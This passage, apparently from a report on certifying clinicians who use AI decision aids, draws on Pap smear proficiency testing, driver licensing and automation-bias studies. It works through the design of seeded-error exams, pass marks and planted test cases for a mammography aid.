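| Share who failed | 33% | 8% | 16% |

Better reading may explain part of the early improvement, but candidates also became used to the exam, and the slides may have improved. *Comments on Gynecologic Cytology Proficiency Testing* (Birdsong, 2006) reports that the first programme checked how reliably people could interpret its slides only as results came in during 2005. Some people may therefore have failed that year because of a bad slide.

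The Pap proficiency exam has barred very few people. Crothers, Blond and Chmara (2014) report in *Pap proficiency testing* that only six physicians and no cytotechnologists in the College of American Pathologists' programme failed two or three retests between 2006 and 2013. But they think the exam discouraged pathologists who screen slides alone, the group with the highest failure rate, from continuing.

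The later figures are consistent with this. Between 2005 and 2025, the number of these pathologists taking the exam fell by 61%, while the total number of people tested fell by 33%. Other changes in cervical screening could also have reduced the number of these pathologists, so the figures don't prove that the exam drove them away.

#### Does the score reflect real work?

A study commissioned by the CDC compared exam results with everyday performance. For each of 85 people, a contractor rechecked 500 slides that the person had already read at work. Their accuracy on those slides had a "moderate" correlation with their scores on both a glass-slide test and a computer test. CMS says this means the correlation was unlikely to be due to chance, but that doesn't show how well a score predicts a person's work.

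The study also had technical weaknesses. The researchers hadn't tried out the test slides beforehand, and the 500 rechecked slides didn't have diagnoses confirmed by three pathologists. Still, none of the four AI competency lists compared earlier has even this much evidence behind it.

Ten slides are too few to measure one person precisely. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong and a candidate needs nine right answers to pass. Someone who reads 95% of slides correctly will fail about 9% of the time. Someone who reads 85% correctly will pass 54% of the time, or 79% of the time with one retest. The real scoring is more complicated because it gives partial credit, but it has the same problem.

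In British results cited by Birdsong, 63 people took a similar test seven times. Seven failed one round despite scoring highly in the others, and the testing also identified three poor performers. Unlike a single short exam, several rounds can distinguish a bad day from a lasting problem.

There is no good evidence that the exam has helped patients. Crothers and colleagues point out that the US cervical cancer rate fell only slightly, from 6.93 per 100,000 in 2006 to 6.73 in 2011. The rate had been falling since 1975, and the introduction of tests for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, could also explain the later decline.

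Birdsong put the direct and indirect costs of the national exam at more than $10 million. By then, 99 of 12,786 people had failed four times or dropped out, so the exam had cost about $100,000 for each of those 99. This figure excludes any benefit from people studying harder or from unsuitable readers giving up before they took the exam.

#### The case against the exam

*Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* (Birdsong, Howell and colleagues, 2006) sets out the objections of a group of professional societies, which wanted most people to take the exam every five years and argued that the slides needed much better checking. In another programme, three experts had agreed on the diagnosis of every slide, but when ordinary readers tried them, between 9% and 32% of the abnormal slides proved too inconsistent to use, depending on the type of slide and abnormality.

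Errors planted in an AI exam need the same kind of trial run. If competent radiologists disagree about whether the aid's output is wrong, an examiner can't fairly penalize a candidate for accepting it.

The societies also considered the scoring out of date. Pathologists lost half the points for confusing low-grade and high-grade abnormalities, even though the distinction mattered much less to the patient than it once had. By 2006, doctors recommended the same next step for both, a close examination of the cervix.

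Some laboratories had also begun using computers to mark areas of a slide that might be abnormal. The exam didn't allow for this, so it tested some people on a way of working they no longer used. Testing radiologists without their AI aid would have the same flaw if the exam were meant to measure how well they work with it.

The professional societies' most basic objection was to testing people individually, because a reader who is unsure about a slide can often ask a colleague. They preferred to test the laboratory as a whole.

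#### Why individual testing survived

CMS had two replies besides the wording of the law. First, CMS (2009) pointed out in a fact sheet that most Pap tests have only one screener and no second review. Second, individual tests in Maryland showed that some people and groups, including pathologists who worked without a cytotechnologist, failed more often than others. A single score for each laboratory would probably have hidden these differences.

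Which side is right depends on whether people make the final decision alone. In the German screening study, cases with an accepted alert went to a consensus conference before any recall, so testing a radiologist alone would exaggerate the harm of accepting a false alert. In a clinic where one radiologist makes the final decision, an individual test is much closer to real conditions.

Consumer groups, by contrast, sued the government in 1993 for making the exam too easy. Candidates had two hours to read ten slides, or five an hour, while the rules allowed cytotechnologists to read up to 12.5 an hour at work. The law called for testing under normal working conditions as far as practicable. A district court agreed with the consumer groups, but an appeals court let the government keep the time limit if it properly explained its reasons.

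The government explained that the exam had a higher proportion of abnormal slides, which take longer to read, and that 12.5 slides an hour was a maximum rather than a typical pace. An exam for people who use AI tools would have the same problem. It would need many more wrong outputs than a good tool normally produces, because otherwise measuring over-reliance would take thousands of cases. But extra time to examine those outputs could make candidates look more careful than they are at work.

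In 2009, CMS proposed making the exam less frequent, adding slides and requiring programmes to try out every slide first. Most of the comments were requests to replace the exam with a continuing education programme, which the law didn't allow, according to CMS's *Cytology Proficiency Testing*. CMS withdrew the proposal in 2011 and promised to carry out most of the experts' recommendations through guidance and administrative policy (CMS, 2011). The ten-slide exam adopted in 1992 therefore remains in the regulations.

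The College of American Pathologists, a critic of the exam that asked for a one-year delay in 2004, now helps run it. CMS's *Proficiency Testing Programs* lists the College and the American Society for Clinical Pathology as the two organizations approved for 2026. This puts people who know the work in charge, but it also means that the profession's own societies supply the test their members must pass.

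### The driver's licence

*Certifiable Artificial Intelligence Through Data Fusion* (Blasch, Bin and Liu, 2021) suggests modelling AI certification on the driver's licence. The car is certified first, and the driver is then assessed in a certified car. Similarly, AI hardware and software would first be certified for a particular kind of data and use, and then the person who works with them would be assessed.

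Checking the tool before testing its operator matters because a failed test is hard to interpret if the tool might be unfit. Mammography similarly has separate requirements for devices and for the radiologists who read the images, so certifying a radiologist can't make up for a bad device.

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) describes how drivers start with a learner's permit, take a written and a practical exam, and can lose their licence for poor performance. Pilots and nuclear power plant operators face stricter requirements, including minimum education and minimum hours of supervised operation. A hospital could introduce a similar permit stage by having a colleague review a radiologist's decisions when the radiologist first uses a new AI tool.

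Driving licences are a less useful model for deciding how many tools one certificate should cover. Most cars have similar controls, so a person who learns in one can usually drive another. But AI aids that look alike can fail in different ways, so a general licence to use mammography AI would be weaker evidence of skill with a particular product than a driving licence is of skill with a particular car.

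Drivers normally make decisions without recommendations from the car, so a driving test doesn't include deliberately wrong recommendations to see whether the candidate catches them. A closer comparison to a test for operators of AI decision tools would be a driving test in which the navigation system sometimes directs the candidate the wrong way down a one-way street.

Lohn also points out that human operators vary, which offers some protection against all of them failing in the same way, but copies of one AI system share the same faults. If 500 radiologists use the same aid, a particular kind of scar could produce false alerts for all of them. When one hospital discovers such a fault, every certified user of that version needs to hear about it.

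### Where AI tools don't fit

#### Frequent updates

All these schemes work best when the tool stays much the same between assessments. AI tools may change in that time, as happened with the model updates during the German study. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, describes a similar problem in cybersecurity, where constantly changing products are hard to certify and more detailed certificates may go out of date sooner.

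The laboratory rule partly solves this problem, because staff must show competence after a change of method before they report more results. Someone would still have to decide which software updates count as a change of method. A new font shouldn't require another exam, but a new model that makes different mistakes might, even if its overall accuracy stays the same.

Certification rules also need to allow for change. CDEI notes that some aviation requirements specify the outcome without prescribing how to achieve it. The Pap smear regulations instead fixed the number of slides, the time limit and the pass mark, and a 2009 attempt to change them failed. For an AI tool, regulation could require evidence that operators catch the tool's important errors and leave the number and type of test cases to guidance.

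#### Unclear limits

It is harder to say where an AI tool stops being reliable than to say which test a laboratory technician is running or which imaging technique a mammography clinic uses. Lohn argues that neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI tools, perform gradually worse as cases become less like the ones they were trained on. There may therefore be no sharp line between safe and unsafe use.

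A certificate still has to state the limits within which a tool should be used. The developer of the mammography aid described earlier tested it on women aged 50 to 69, but the aid won't suddenly fail on a woman of 49, and it may already do badly on some women of 60 with unusual scars. The age range is a useful warning, but an output isn't safe to accept just because the patient falls within it. Candidates should therefore face difficult cases inside the stated limits as well as obvious ones outside them.

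General-purpose chatbots fit these certification models least well. A doctor might use the same chatbot to summarize a letter and to suggest a diagnosis. A certificate for "using the chatbot" would cover too many tasks to show competence at any one of them, so an assessor would have to certify the doctor for a particular task, such as checking summaries of patients' records against the originals.

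#### Errors that look plausible

Laboratories run quality-control checks to find out whether their equipment and procedures are working properly. A hospital can similarly test its AI aid by regularly running it on old cases with known diagnoses. These tests can reveal a general decline in accuracy, but a radiologist can't use them to determine whether the alert on today's patient is wrong, because a false alert looks much like a correct one.

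Reading Pap smears is the closest comparison to operating an AI decision tool. Nothing alerts a reader who overlooks a few abnormal cells, so the mistake shows up only when the reading is checked against the right answer. That is a good reason to test people on cases with known answers instead of relying on their hours of training or confidence.

An AI exam needs the tool's output for every case, in addition to what the Pap smear exam needs. A new version of the tool may change those outputs, although the diagnoses stay valid. Examiners would have to run the cases through the new version and check whether enough outputs were still wrong to test whether candidates over-rely on the tool.

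In the sectors that CDEI studied, certification was one of the last parts of governance to mature, after principles, standards and ways of checking compliance. A national certificate for AI operators may therefore not come soon. But a hospital can already apply the laboratory model by watching its radiologists at work and testing them on cases from its own archive.

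## How can training and a test be designed for one tool?

A hospital can build a test for one AI tool from old cases whose outcomes it knows. A test with 20 wrong outputs will fail most operators who miss too many errors. Including correct outputs as well prevents operators from passing by rejecting everything. A good score doesn't guarantee good decisions at work, where errors are rarer and people are probably less alert.

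This section uses the mammography aid described earlier, with its 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, as an example. Tsuei cites a four-step method for developing a medical competency: list the skills, plan the training, choose the assessment and set the pass level. Much of the discussion about AI has stayed on the first step.

### Breaking the task into steps

Design starts with a task analysis, which describes what the operator does and what can go wrong at each step. The National Commission for Certifying Agencies (NCCA) accredits certification programmes. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Certification Programs* (2025) allows a programme to use AI to analyse data about a job, but still requires it to get information from people who do the job or plan to. For the mammography aid, the designers would watch radiologists use it and ask when it has misled them.

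"Check the output" is too vague to be a step. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and an AI agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden error. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

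Participants made 71 attempts at tasks with a hidden error. They made some check of their own in 65 attempts, but they made a targeted check, meaning a check of something the task made risky, in only 40. They produced evidence of the error in 35 attempts and recognized it in 30. They fixed the error in 28, two of them without a targeted check.

Similarly, a radiologist who looks again at an outlined region may still not recognize it as a scar. The task analysis should therefore treat suspecting a scar, looking up the woman's surgical history, comparing the region with her earlier mammograms and making the decision as separate steps. A radiologist who never opens the surgical history needs different practice from one who opens it but misreads the image.

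### Listing the tool's failures

The hospital then lists the ways the aid goes wrong. It can use the developer's manual, its own fault reports and the results of running the aid on archived images.

| Failure | Example | What a proficient radiologist does |
|---|---|---|
| False alert | The aid outlines a surgical scar | Keeps the reading of "normal" |
| Missed cancer | The aid gives a visible tumour a low score | Recalls the woman anyway |
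| Misplaced outline | The aid marks harmless tissue beside a tumour | Finds the tumour and reports its true position |
| Unsuitable patient | The aid scores a woman outside its stated age range | Disregards the score |
| No output | The score is missing | Reads the image unaided and reports the fault |

Training should cover every important kind of failure, because practice with one may not help with another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, and half also saw it miss two of ten faults during training.

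When the aid later missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning also overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with misses. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of students followed it, with no real difference between the groups. Each group had only about a dozen students, so the percentages are uncertain. Still, the results suggest that radiologists who practise only on false alerts could trust a low score even when a cancer is visible.

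### Writing the training

#### A first reading before the output

Trainees should read each image and record a decision before the aid shows them anything. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes this order as standard practice with mammogram detection software. It cites laboratory work in which participants detected cancer better this way than when they saw the software's marks from the start.

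The first reading also lets the trainer measure what the aid changed. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared people's readings of X-rays before and after they saw an AI's output. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

Trainees should also explain why they changed their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reread mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Some changed their rating because the output drew their attention to something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. Trainees who change an answer because they trust the AI more need feedback even if it was right, because the same habit will mislead them when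 it is wrong.

#### Feedback on seeded errors

Trainees then practise on cases that include errors added on purpose, and they need to learn the correct answer after each case. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser. For some people the adviser had always been right, and for others it had always been wrong.

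People who saw the correct answer after each conversation followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. People who never saw the answers followed the reliable adviser 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48% of the time, so they had not learned which adviser was reliable. Radiologists often have the same problem in screening, where it may take years to find out whether an alert they rejected was correct. A trainer who uses archived cases can show them the correct answer immediately.

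For example, a trainee reads an image as normal, then changes the decision to a recall after the aid outlines a pale line. The screen then shows that the woman had surgery at that spot and that the line looked the same two years later. A few cases afterwards, the trainee sees a similar outline where a small cancer has grown beside a scar. Without that second case, the trainee might learn to ignore every alert near a scar.

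Seeing too many errors can make people reject good advice as well as bad. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested an exercise in which people examined an AI system's mistakes. The researchers hoped it would make reliance more appropriate, but people relied on the system less, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses early. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of diagram-drawing tasks. The more errors people saw, the less they used it.

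Using a tool less is sensible if it really fails as often as it does in training, but the error rate in training is artificial. Trainers should tell radiologists how often the aid is wrong in their own clinic and include cases where it found cancers that people tend to miss. After the course, trainers need to measure under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic and concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The students who followed the wrong diagnosis and the trained doctors in Lahore who accepted seeded errors fit this view. But the drop from 80% to 18% suggests that practice can reduce some errors without eliminating them. A hospital therefore has to test people after the course to find out whether it worked.

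#### Supervised use

After the practice cases, the radiologist uses the aid on current patients while a supervisor reviews each decision before anyone acts on it. Usually neither knows the true diagnosis yet, so the supervisor checks how the radiologist reached the decision, such as whether they recorded a first reading and whether they opened the earlier images before dismissing an alert. Supervised work also exposes the radiologist to interruptions and a queue of waiting cases, which a practice session may leave out.

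Colleagues can keep learning from each other's mistakes. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a scheme in which senior residents present selected reading errors to junior residents for discussion. A breast clinic could do the same with errors that the aid caused.

### Choosing the test cases

Examiners need to know the right answer for every case. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, used cases of cancer confirmed by biopsy and cases of healthy women whose images had stayed normal for at least two years. Other fields may lack such a clear standard. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, cite a study at three hospitals in which reviewers agreed in only 36% of cases on when sepsis had begun.

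The wrong outputs should preferably be mistakes that the current version of the aid makes, because invented ones may look odd. False alerts are easy to find. In the earlier example of 1,000 women, the aid produced 99 false alerts but missed only one cancer. To find ten missed cancers, the hospital should run the aid on about 100 mammograms from women with confirmed cancer.

The correct outputs in a test need as much care as the seeded errors. An operator who rejects every output would get a perfect score on a test made only of errors. Adding easy correct outputs is not much better, because almost everyone accepts an alert on an obvious tumour. The test should include correct alerts on subtle cancers that many radiologists miss on their own, and correct low scores for healthy tissue that looks strange.

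Trainees must not see the exam cases in advance. NCCA requires a "firewall" between training and certification, which is difficult in a small hospital where the same radiologist may teach the course and write the exam. Several hospitals could solve this by pooling cases and examining each other's staff.

### Scoring the test

Suppose the exam has 60 cases, and the tool's output is wrong in 20 of them and right in 40. The exam needs a separate pass mark for each group, because a combined score can hide over-reliance on the tool.

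The examiner must also decide how to use the first readings. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases where the person at first disagreed with the AI, which leaves fewer cases to measure. If a radiologist initially disagreed with 12 of the 20 wrong outputs, only those 12 count.

A reasonable compromise is to base the pass or fail on the final decision, which affects the patient, and to use the switches for feedback. Scoring only the switches would overlook the error of a radiologist who missed a cancer both before and after seeing the aid's low score.

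#### How many errors are enough?

Luck matters a lot in a short test, as it does in the ten-slide Pap smear exam. If an operator catches a share *c* of errors in the long run, the chance of catching exactly *k* out of *n* seeded errors is

C(*n*, *k*) × *c*^*k* × (1 − *c*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* errors from *n*. Adding this up for every passing score gives the operator's chance of passing. The pass mark in the following table is always 80%.

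| Seeded errors | Pass mark | Catches 90% of errors | Catches 80% | Catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 93% pass | 68% pass | 38% pass |
| 20 | 16 | 96% pass | 63% pass | 24% pass |
| 40 | 32 | 98% pass | 59% pass | 11% pass |

If the pass mark is 80% and the test contains ten errors, more than a third of operators who catch only 70% of errors will pass. With 20 errors, about a quarter will pass, and with 40, about a ninth. A longer test of any practical length helps little with operators who catch exactly 80%, because they are right at the pass mark.

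Raising the pass mark is a poor substitute for adding cases. If the examiner keeps 20 errors but requires 18, only 4% of operators who catch 70% of errors will pass, but 32% of those who catch 90% will now fail. Retests make it easier to pass. With a pass mark of 16 and one retest on new cases, an operator who catches 70% has a 42% chance of passing at least once.

The same calculation applies to the right outputs. If candidates must accept at least 36 of the 40, someone who wrongly rejects 5% of right outputs will pass this part 95% of the time, and someone who rejects 20% will pass 8% of the time. Candidates must pass both parts, so a good operator who catches 90% of errors and rejects 5% of right outputs has about a 9% chance of failing at the first attempt.

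These figures assume that every case is equally hard and that one answer doesn't affect the next. They also treat all errors as one kind. If the 20 errors are ten false alerts and ten missed cancers, a radiologist can pass with 16 by catching every false alert but only six of the missed cancers. A hospital needs 20 errors of each kind to measure both as well as the test in the table's middle row measures errors overall.

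An exam with 40 wrong outputs and 40 right ones would still be feasible. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' test session read 100 mammograms in about three hours. At that pace, the exam would take about two and a half hours, plus the time to look at each image again with the aid.

### Setting the pass mark

The 80% pass mark was an assumption. A common way to set a pass mark is the Angoff method, in which experts estimate how a barely competent candidate would do on each case. Experts who find this difficult can picture 100 barely competent candidates and estimate how many would get the case right, as *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* explains. The organizer averages the experts' estimates for each case and adds up the averages to get the pass mark.

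Here is an invented example with three judges and five seeded errors.

| Seeded error | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alert on a typical scar | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| False alert on overlapping tissue | 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Low score for an obvious cancer | 95% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Low score for a subtle cancer | 50% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Outline beside the cancer | 75% | 85% | 80% | 80% |

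The averages add up to 375%, so a barely competent candidate should catch 3.75 of the five errors, or 75%. On a test with 20 errors of similar difficulty, the pass mark would be 15. The judges would repeat the exercise for the correct outputs.

A one-point change in the pass mark makes a big difference. An operator who catches 70% of errors has a 24% chance of passing if the mark is 16, and a 42% chance if it is 15.

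#### How far to trust the judges

*Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* calls it practically impossible to estimate a borderline candidate's chance of answering each question correctly. Results from a medical school in the United Arab Emirates, reported in *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, suggest that it is at least very hard. Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026) trained ten teachers for two hours and asked them to rate 120 questions. The most lenient teacher's average rating was 59% and the strictest teacher's was 81%.

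On a test with 20 seeded errors, those two judges would have set pass marks of 12 and 17. An operator who catches 70% of errors would have an 89% chance of passing with a mark of 12 and an 11% chance with a mark of 17.

Panels reduce the effect of any one judge. Kassab and colleagues estimated that reliability, on a scale where 1 is perfect, would rise from 0.53 with four judges to 0.85 with 20. *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests* cites a simulation that suggested using 15 judges for 80 questions, or 20 for only 15 questions. One breast clinic is unlikely to have that many experts, which is another reason for hospitals to share an exam.

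*Insights into the Angoff method* describes a variant in which judges see each other's estimates and then vote again, which brings the estimates closer together. Judges can still agree on a wrong estimate, so before the second vote the organizer should show them how practising radiologists did on the same cases in a trial run.

Kassab and colleagues also had five large language models rate the questions. The models' ratings averaged 68.9%, almost the same as the teachers' 69.1%, and agreed with one another more closely than the teachers' ratings did. But these were written questions with supplied answers, so the models might do worse at predicting which mammograms will mislead a radiologist. NCCA allows AI to suggest changes to a pass mark but leaves the judgement to qualified people.

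The method used to set a pass mark can matter more than the choice of judges. Tappan, Freeland and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, set pass marks for a test of how well physical therapy students help patients move in bed. The Angoff method gave 67.8%. The borderline group method, which averages the scores of students whom examiners considered borderline, gave 86.1%. Of 92 earlier students, 98.9% would have passed under the first mark and 60.9% under the second.

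Tappan and colleagues preferred a third approach, which sets a higher pass mark for items essential to patient safety. Their judges required 85% on those items and 66% on the rest. Examiners' overall verdicts on students also matched their results on the safety items more closely than they matched their total scores. For the mammography aid, the hospital could set a higher pass mark for cases where the aid gives an obvious cancer a low score than for false alerts.

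The accuracy formula given earlier sets a minimum pass mark that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In its worked example, the operator has to catch more than 45% of the tool's errors to do better than the tool alone. A panel that proposes a pass mark below nine out of 20 would be certifying people who make the tool's results worse. But the formula counts all errors equally, so the pass mark for missed cancers should probably be much higher than this minimum.

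### Checking scores against performance at work

A radiologist who does well in an exam may do worse in the clinic. Evans and colleagues added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to a hospital's routine screening over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognizing a planted case. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one session they knew was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers.

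All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed at work, so those seven were visible to people who looked hard enough. The group probably missed them at work because only about 1% of images there showed cancer, compared with half in the session, and people who rarely find something become less ready to report it. The two settings also differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

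An exam for an AI tool includes more of the tool's errors, and more cancers, than routine work does. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable. Similarly, participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came directly after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only weak evidence that alertness fades quickly.

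According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable, they are doing several things at once and they are at the end of a shift. A candidate in a quiet exam room who meets an error in every second or third case works under none of these conditions.

A hospital can't fix this by making errors as rare in the exam as they are at work. The mammography aid is wrong in 10% of cases, so an exam with 20 errors would need 200 mammograms, or about six hours of reading. Almost all of those errors would be false alerts. To include ten missed cancers at their natural rate, the exam would need 10,000 mammograms and take 300 hours.

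#### Unannounced test cases

The alternative is to plant test cases in routine work, which Evans and colleagues suggest as a form of quality control. The hospital gives an archived mammogram an invented name, attaches the aid's wrong output and adds the case to a radiologist's list. The software must keep the case out of real medical records. In the original study, radiologists did not learn that a case was planted unless they tried to file an abnormal report.

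Planted cases would let the hospital check whether its exam works. If radiologists with high exam scores also catch more planted errors, the exam measures something useful. If they don't, the hospital should change the exam before it refuses anyone a certificate. If everyone does worse at work than on the exam, the cause is more likely to be workload or the design of the alert than individual skill.

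The main limitation is again the number of cases. Each radiologist in Evans and colleagues' study saw about eight planted images in nine months. At that pace, giving each of the 14 radiologists 20 planted cancers would take more than four years. Planting more would make cancers less rare, and the hospital wants to test how radiologists perform when cancers are rare. Planted cases are therefore better for judging an exam or a whole department than for failing one person, and several hospitals would have to combine their results.

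Planted cases may also change how people read images. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested in laboratory experiments whether planted cases improve detection. They shifted people's threshold for reporting a tumour, but there was no convincing evidence that they helped people tell tumours from healthy tissue any better than having two people read each image did. A hospital that plants many cases might therefore recall more patients without reading their images more accurately.

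Planted cases also take time away from real patients. Radiologists should know that the hospital uses them, even if they don't know when, and should consent, as the radiologists in the original study did.

### Why self-assessment can't replace a test

Doctors are poor judges of their own competence, so asking radiologists whether they feel ready can't replace a test, though it would be much cheaper. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies that compared doctors' ratings of their own competence with outside measurements. Davis told HealthDay, in *Doctors Often Overestimate Their Expertise*, that doctors appeared to have misjudged their competence in two-thirds of the 17 studies. That figure is a share of studies, not of doctors, and the review predates today's AI tools.

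Newer experiments show a similar problem among people who use AI. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who failed to fix a hidden error still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases (79%). In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when participants had fixed the error and 4.12 when they hadn't, so a supervisor could not have used the ratings to decide whose work to check.

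Feedback improved the participants' work more than their judgment of it. After the first round they saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. But their average confidence in the solutions that still had errors stayed close to 4. People who often used AI agents were no better at finding the errors than those who rarely did, so experience with AI can't replace a test either.

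Clinicians' confidence can be equally uninformative. In the autism study by Leroy and colleagues, clinicians tended to be more confident when the software was on, but their confidence was unrelated to whether its suggestion was right.

People may not know how much they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would prefer to use AI for 33% of a set of simple tasks, but when they had the option, people used it for 47%. The researchers found no evidence that AI saved them time or effort. The tasks were not medical decisions, but the gap between stated preference and actual use is a reason to log how radiologists use the aid instead of asking them.

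Self-assessment is still useful for learning. Sixteen of the programmers fixed one hidden error and missed another. On a five-point scale, they rated their own checking almost a point higher, on average, for the task where they fixed the error. A radiologist who notices "I checked that one less carefully than usual" has a good reason to look again. But people use such scales differently, so the ratings can't show which of two radiologists is more careful.

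### Testing human oversight for legal compliance

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance with rules such as those in the AI Act. An auditor can work through a checklist, or researchers can measure whether the people overseeing the system catch its errors.

A hospital can complete a checklist in an afternoon by confirming, for example, that someone has told the radiologist about automation bias and that the system has a stop button. It could satisfy every item even if its radiologists accept most false alerts.

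Measuring performance avoids this weakness but costs far more. Langer and colleagues point out that it requires people who know how to run such studies, and that results from one setting may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test after the software or the staff change. Small companies would find this especially hard.

Even a well-run test can't settle whether a hospital complies with the Act, because the Act sets no pass mark. If radiologists catch 75% of seeded errors, their hospital might call that a success and a regulator might call it a failure. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and companies could justify their choices after the fact. A hospital can make its case more credible by choosing its pass mark before it sees the results and recording the reasons.

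Some legal aims are harder to test than a cancer diagnosis. If an employer uses AI to rank job applicants, an examiner could plant a factual error, such as a missing degree, and see whether the recruiter notices it. Planting an unfair ranking is much harder, because a ranking can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once. A recruiter could pass a test of factual errors and still approve discriminatory rankings.

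Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by measuring performance when a checklist is inconclusive. For a high-risk diagnostic tool, requiring both would make more sense. The checklist would cover what a test of individuals can't, such as whether radiologists have enough time and the authority to overrule the aid. The seeded errors would show whether they use that authority well.

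A poor result may be due to the software's messages rather than the radiologists. In Patterson and Kunar's experiments, people without medical expertise missed fewer cancers when the software showed only definite warnings than when its messages were less certain or appeared on every image.

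## Why should domain experts judge proficiency, and where do they need help?

NIST's advice on operator proficiency covers domain experts, who are qualified in the field where they use a tool. In health care these are physicians, whose expertise is in medicine, not data science. They rarely help design the tool, and NIST thinks they probably don't need to know machine learning. It sees the challenge as "leveraging, and not replacing, practitioner domain expertise".

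Domain experts need to learn what an AI tool can and cannot do. Wrong suggestions misled even the very experienced radiologists whom Dratsch and colleagues tested, and NIST's own playbook recommends training on a tool's known limitations. NIST therefore goes too far when it also says that the challenge is not to educate users about what the AI can do.

The passage concerns what operators know and doesn't address who should examine them. A good radiologist may be a poor examiner, and a data scientist with access to medical records could write an exam without a radiologist's help. The case for expert examiners is therefore stronger for some of an examiner's tasks than for others.

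*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who hold that expert intuition is valid when a field is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Biopsies give radiologists plenty of feedback on what cancer looks like. Radiologists get much less feedback on whether they were right to reject an alert, so their opinions about rejected alerts deserve less trust.

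### Choosing realistic cases

A data scientist who picks exam cases at random from a hospital's database, or picks those where the tool was least certain, won't identify the cases that would mislead a competent operator. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) describes a competition in which people solved data-science problems with AI agents. Some participants improved their models by adding information based on clinical protocols, which nobody could have inferred from the data alone.

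In a children's intensive care unit, routine respiratory treatments set off about 15% of the automated alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, according to *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*. Someone who saw these alerts only in a spreadsheet would see false alerts with no explanation. A nurse who gives the treatments could recognize the cause and write an exam case that requires the candidate to check what happened to the child just before the alert.

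Experts also consider the person who will use the answer. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compared criteria that experts, lay users and LLMs wrote for judging AI answers about nutrition and maths teaching. The experts drew on their disciplines and on the needs of an imagined user, and their criteria went well beyond the question.

But experts may not know how a model fails. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists tested an AI system that answered questions about scholarly papers. They carefully checked numbers, tables and figures, but most never checked whether the citations were accurate. An exam based only on their instincts would have left out citation errors.

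Seeing a model's results doesn't necessarily help. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) describes an experiment in which 105 doctors treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI labelled half the patients as having high sensitivity to a drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were uninformative, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

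The doctors learned each patient's outcome immediately, but they gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. In a second experiment, the doctors did not notice that the drug had no effect.

This result shows that doctors can be bad at detecting a faulty classification from a series of results. A data scientist could have found the fault by counting recoveries under each label. The result doesn't show that doctors would miss an obvious error in their own field, because the disease was invented and medical knowledge was no use.

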